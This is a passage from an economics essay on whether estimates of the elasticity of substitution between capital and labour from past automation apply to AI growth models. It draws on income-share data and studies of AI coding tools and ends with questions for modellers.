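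The break-even σ is 1/η, which is always above 1, so every case in which tasks are complements falls below it. If η is 0.5, the break-even σ is 2, far above any estimate in the range that AI modellers borrow. A low elasticity even helps automation. As data accumulate, the tasks that machines already do become cheap and capital becomes cheap relative to labour, so firms use machines for the next task too. Above the break-even value, capital can instead concentrate on the tasks with the most data, and people keep the rest.

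The result depends on the assumption that more data improve machines without limit at every task, which past automation cannot confirm. It also describes the long-run outcome, not how soon it arrives. Without growth in the capital stock, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly, so some human work remains for a long time. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, growth explodes even if tasks are strong complements. They also find that if data from each task help with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows at any σ.

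In Restrepo's chapter on an economy where computing systems can do all relevant work, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what people do, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Conclusions of this kind depend on the price of computing power, rather than on σ as under partial automation.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's two stronger arguments treats AI systems as workers that the economy can build for about $15,000 each. That figure combines 2023 hardware prices with a central estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. If an economy saves at least a fifth of its output, the number of workers and machines can then grow fast enough for output to rise by more than 30 per cent a year, even without new technology. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as that estimate, they consider explosive growth unlikely at those prices. Anyone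 checking this argument should therefore give varying the cost of a digital worker much higher priority than varying the elasticity.

### A stable result is not always a sound one

Some results hardly change with σ because of how the model uses it. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) asks how productive AI must become before a government could fund a universal transfer worth 11 per cent of GDP from AI income. With σ at 0.66, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at automatable tasks. Across Knoblach and colleagues' whole range for σ, this threshold varies only from 4.9 to 6.4. Raising the government's share of AI income from 14.5 to 33 per cent lowers it to 3.2, so the threshold depends more on tax policy than on σ.

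Much of this stability comes from Nayebi's choice to let more capable AI increase the weight of automated tasks in the economy, not the amount of each task that machines do. In the usual formulation, the cost disease would shrink the income share of automated tasks, so more capable AI would make the transfer harder to fund. Nayebi defends the choice by arguing that the usual formulation would mechanically weaken the effect of AI when tasks are hard to substitute, but that weakening is what a σ below 1 means in the other models.

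The central case also fails a simpler check. The model deducts 60 per cent of AI income for operating costs and gives the government 14.5 per cent of the rest, which is 5.8 per cent of AI income. To pay out 11 per cent of GDP, AI income would have to be 1.9 times GDP, which is impossible at any σ. With a government share of 33 per cent, AI income would have to reach 83 per cent of GDP, which is possible in principle but would leave at most 17 per cent of GDP for wages.

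## Judging whether values from past automation apply to AI

A break-even test compares the elasticity of substitution required for a conclusion with the published estimates. It cannot show whether estimates from decades of tractors, machine tools and office computers also hold for AI. That depends on whether the elasticity is determined by the kind of machine or by the work itself.

### Why a value might carry over

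In task-based models such as Jones and Tonetti's, σ describes only how tasks combine into a product, not who does them. A better machine raises the productivity of capital at some tasks, and a machine that takes over a worker's task raises the share of tasks that are automated, but neither changes σ.

A house needs walls, wiring and a roof. If a robot takes over bricklaying, walls become cheap, but a house with twice as many bricks still needs wiring. This is true whether a bricklayer or an AI-guided robot lays the bricks. If σ is a property of houses, a value estimated when builders were adopting cranes should still hold when they adopt AI-guided robots.

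The strongest argument for applying past estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, to AI is that σ is separate from the share of tasks automated and the speed at which machines improve. Critics often object that AI is more general than earlier machines, improves faster or can do intellectual work. These claims may be true, but they concern the automated share and the speed of improvement, so a modeller who accepts them should change those parameters and leave σ unchanged.

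The argument for using past values is weaker when a new technology changes which tasks a product needs. Online booking replaced the travel agent's typing, but it also removed the need for the shop, the brochure and the phone call. AI could change products in the same way, and an old elasticity would then describe a way of working that firms have abandoned. Computers have been changing how firms work for half a century, though, so we can use data from that period to test whether elasticities hold through such changes.

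### Computers' share of income

Computers are the past machines most similar to AI. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of private business income rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent.

The fall in computers' income share from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent supports a σ below 1, but on its own it is too small to support a value as low as 0.3. In a CES model, the income share of a group of tasks is its weight multiplied by its relative price to the power 1 − σ. Suppose, for illustration, that computing became 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods, so that after 24 years its relative price was 8 per cent of its starting level. If computers had done the same tasks throughout, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their share to 0.7 per cent. A σ of about 0.86 would have cut it to 3.0 per cent.

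The tasks that computers do changed over this period. With σ at 0.3, the group of tasks would have had to grow about fourfold since 2000 to keep computers' share at 3.0 per cent. That is believable for a period that includes the smartphone, but nobody has measured it. The starting date also matters, because 2000 was the peak of an investment boom. Measured from the level before the boom, the fall is about half as large.

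Spending on AI, by contrast, is rising while its price falls. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. Spending per unit of output therefore fell by almost 90 per cent a year. If AI had done the same tasks throughout, these figures would imply a σ of about 1.4.

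But AI was taking on new tasks during those two years, and some of the spending went to training future systems rather than current output. With σ at 0.3, the set of tasks that AI does would have had to grow roughly tenfold each year to produce the same rise in spending. Growth that fast is possible from a tiny base, but not for long. Computers' share also rose while they were spreading quickly, so AI's rising share does not yet contradict the older pattern.

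### Objections to the borrowed values

#### AI may replace the operator

Most past machines needed someone to run them. An excavator needed a driver and a computer needed a user, so new machines also created work for people. If AI can drive the excavator, a new excavator no longer creates work for a driver. In a talk in May 2026, Jones contrasted radiologists, who do much more than read scans, with Uber drivers, whose wages fall if AI automates every task in their job.

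In a task-based model, driving an excavator is one more task. AI that takes it over raises the automated share and leaves σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unchanged. That is a good reason to keep past values of the task elasticity, but a weaker one for keeping the published estimates, which mostly compare capital with labour. Some of the complementarity in those data may come from machines and operators working together on the same task. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out such pairs, because its firms use either a machine or a person for each task. If AI replaces the operators, the published values are too low. Firms' ability to automate new tasks biases the same values upwards, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

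Operators may also be needed for longer than this objection assumes. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studies 420 tasks that involve computer vision. Making a vision system nearly perfect costs far more than making it good, so the cheapest choice is often to have AI do part of a task and people do the rest. The paper estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11 per cent of the pay attached to these tasks, mostly through partial automation. That percentage rises sharply if one AI service can spread its development costs over the whole economy. Because the result concerns how much work AI takes over, it supports assuming a lower automated share, not a lower σ.

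#### Firms need time to redesign their work

Substitution is easier over long periods. A factory owner can respond to cheaper machines by buying a few within a year, or by rebuilding the factory around them over thirty years. Jones notes that electricity and computers changed the economy over 50 years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained people in new skills. An elasticity estimated over a few years may therefore be too low for a forecast of 2060.

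One reply to this objection is that the long-run estimates from earlier studies are still below 1, and that computers' share of income fell after firms had had decades to adapt. Another is that someone who expects AI to transform the economy within five years cannot assume that firms will have thirty years to reorganise. They could argue that AI will speed up the reorganisation, but they would need evidence for that, and studies of earlier machines cannot supply it.

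#### The estimates come from small changes

The four main estimates come from price changes far smaller than those in AI growth models. The cost of AI output appears to have fallen more in one year than relative prices moved over the 34 years of Young's data. Applying the estimated elasticity, σ, to a change of several orders of magnitude assumes that σ stays constant. Economists adopted the CES function largely because a constant σ is convenient.

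Defenders are right that every forecast beyond the data needs some assumption, and that σ could just as well fall as rise. But missing a rise in σ affects the forecast very differently from missing a fall. Suppose an economy spends equally on two groups of tasks, and AI increases the amount of one group while the other stays fixed. The table shows total output, relative to the start, if σ is 0.5 until the first group has grown tenfold and then changes.

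| σ beyond a tenfold increase | Output at 10 times | Output at 1,000 times | Output at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 (no change) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | about 1,600 |

Even if σ later fell to zero, output would end up only about 9 per cent lower than with a constant σ, because the economy has already made most of the gain that a σ of 0.5 allows. A later rise to 1 or 2 would remove the ceiling, though at 1 output would grow slowly, by about 23 per cent for each further tenfold increase. Data from the first tenfold increase could not distinguish any of these cases from a constant σ. A ceiling calculated from a constant σ is therefore close to the lowest output that such data allow, and modellers should not present it as a central estimate.

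### Three ways transfer can fail

An elasticity estimated from past automation may be unsuitable for an AI growth model because the number is wrong, because it describes different inputs, or because the CES function has the wrong shape. These problems affect the model's conclusions differently, and a sensitivity test that varies the elasticity addresses only the first.

If only the value of σ is wrong, the model keeps its structure. If the true σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, for example, tasks are still complements and output under partial automation still has a ceiling, but a higher one. Running the model at several values of σ between 0.3 and 0.87 shows how much the error matters, as long as the true value is within that range.

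If the inputs differ from those in the original study, the true value may lie outside the range. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models labour markets in developing countries, and its results depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. The paper quotes Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 but warns that it concerns traditional capital, not AI. In this model, cheaper AI raises demand for formal workers if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1, so borrowing a value estimated for different inputs could reverse the conclusion.

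Yango's model has a similar weakness. It treats AI as a separate kind of capital, and better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds a threshold. Yango considers a value above the threshold implausible because it is well above standard estimates. But most estimates of substitution between machines and workers come from older machines, so they can make a high value for AI seem less likely but cannot rule it out.

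If the CES function has the wrong shape, conclusions about small changes usually still hold, but conclusions about limits may not. A forecast that doubling the supply of software would raise GDP slightly depends on σ only near today's conditions. A claim about infinite software, or about the date when growth explodes, depends on how σ behaves under conditions nobody has observed.

The assumption that a firm automates a whole task once the machine becomes cheaper can also fail. If Li and colleagues are right about the cost of accuracy, the human part of a task would instead shrink gradually as AI improves, and the measured elasticity of substitution between AI and labour would probably change too. A model that assumes a complete switch could then remove a bottleneck too early, because the small amount of remaining human work would still limit the task's output.

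### Evidence from AI coding tools

Software development offers the best evidence so far because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records to help date each developer's first use of an AI tool, then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

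One study of AI coding tools measured output at several stages. Programmers save related changes to code as a "commit", submit a "pull request" asking colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project, and then publish a version of the software as a release. The number of commits rose by about 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 per cent once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180 per cent once they added agents that work on their own. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases by only 30 per cent.

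The contrast between 180 and 30 per cent is somewhat exaggerated, because the figure for releases leaves out agents that work on their own. These agents cannot publish a release themselves, so Demirer and colleagues count their effect on releases as zero. A fairer comparison is between 140 and 30 per cent, which is still a large drop.

#### How they estimated σ

Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a CES function that combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

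(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

where θ is the weight of the earlier stage. They chose the θ and σ that best reproduce the effects of autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. The table compares the measured gains with two calculations from the formula. One uses these values and starts from the gain in lines. The other starts from the gain in files and uses a σ of 1 with a θ of 0.65.

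| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | σ = 0.25, starting from lines | σ = 1, starting from files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting value | |
| Files | 51% | 54% | starting value |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 31% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 8% |

The low σ estimate of 0.25 comes almost entirely from the drop in the gain between lines and files, from 228 to 51 per cent. From files onwards, a σ of 1 fits about as well. Lines of code are also the least reliable measure of work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that AI can write wordier code, but argue that this does not affect autocomplete because developers accept or reject each suggestion. This argument is only partly convincing, because accepting a long suggestion takes less effort than typing a short one.

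Other assumptions also make 0.25 a rough figure. The calculation uses the same θ and σ at every stage and holds human effort at each later stage fixed. The estimate of σ would be too high if developers put the time they saved into reviewing and testing, and too low if they spent less effort on those stages. Demirer and colleagues rightly describe the production function as highly stylised and the evidence as suggestive.

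The estimate also comes from the first 30 weeks after developers adopted agents. They may need longer to turn extra code into a finished product, and the gain in releases did build up gradually. If this delay explains part of why releases rose less than code, the long-run σ is higher than 0.25.

In one respect, the results for agents support the argument that values from past automation apply to AI. With σ at 0.25, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by a further 20 per cent because they also helped with later stages such as pull requests, so the larger gain does not require a different σ.

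Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, while the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have time to try more apps. Neither explanation shows how easily AI replaces human effort in production, so the flat ratings are not evidence for a low σ.

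#### One company's pull requests

He and colleagues studied a single software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. They collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of developers whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

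The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Part of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. In the preferred estimate, which excludes the effect of those changes, AI multiplied output by 1.46. In a separate month-by-month analysis, the gain grew with experience, from 1.51 times three months after adoption to 1.99 times after nine months. Because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than about the exact amount.

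The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company automated much of the extra review work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less thoroughly, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

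A fixed task elasticity would have captured little of this change. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that people would review every pull request would have predicted a tight bottleneck, but within a year the company had automated much of the review. The episode is therefore better evidence about the automation rate than about σ. He and colleagues do not estimate σ, and could not do so from their data, because AI changed the writing and reviewing of code at the same time.

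Pull requests also come well before the finished product, and Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrink further between pull requests and releases. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure can miss defects that appear later. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than a typical firm's.

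Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth in gains mainly to better models, because early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improved sharply after a new model was released. In the study by He and colleagues, gains rose with use, but the researchers could not separate this from the effect of model releases. A made-up release date they tested, in August 2025, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If the gains come mainly from experience, estimates from the first months after adoption understate what AI can do in the long run.

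#### Other estimates and experiments

Other direct estimates are less informative. A calibrated model from March 2026 of how AI affects wages gives a task elasticity of 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64. A 95 per cent confidence interval would run from below zero to above 4, which includes every value economists have proposed. The estimate depends almost entirely on the fall in the extra pay that educated workers receive, which is itself an imprecise statistic. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are for a different pair of inputs, compute and researchers, and fall on both sides of 1.

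Most experiments with AI measure how much better people become at one task when they use it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature, found productivity gains of about 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. Over 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Such results can help to set the productivity of AI in a model, but they cannot show how far doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of others.

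Weak links could explain the smaller gains outside the laboratory, but so could slow adjustment. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that traditional companies often change little about how they organise work, even when individual workers become more productive. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by following the same firms for several years. If σ is low, the gap between gains at single tasks and gains in final output should persist until AI takes over more of the tasks. If firms are only slow to adjust, the gap should narrow as they reorganise, even with the same AI tools.

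### Questions to ask of a borrowed value

After finding an estimate, converting it and testing the model's sensitivity, a modeller can use these questions to judge whether the value suits AI.

- **Does the model count the same response twice?** It does if it automates tasks as machines improve and also uses an unadjusted capital–labour estimate.
- **What is AI in the model?** GATE treats AI as labour, while Yango treats it as a separate kind of capital. An estimate for factory equipment and workers does not match either of these exactly, so the modeller should explain why it is close enough.
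- **How far does the model go beyond the data?** The modeller can compare the largest change in relative prices or quantities in the model with the largest in the original study. If the conclusion appears only far beyond the data, it is worth rerunning the model with a σ that rises or falls after the first tenfold increase.
- **Did firms have as much time to adjust as they have in the forecast?** A long-run elasticity suits a forecast for 2060 better than one for the next three years. For the shorter forecast, a lower value and incomplete labour reallocation are more realistic.
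- **Does the objection concern σ at all?** Someone who expects AI to do more kinds of work should raise the automated share or the automation rate. Raising σ instead would also make the remaining human tasks easier to do without, which is a separate claim.
- **What evidence would change the value?** AI's share of income is a good candidate. If it keeps rising as AI gets cheaper, even after AI has stopped spreading to new tasks, σ is probably above 1. If it falls as computers' share did after 2000, σ is probably below 1.
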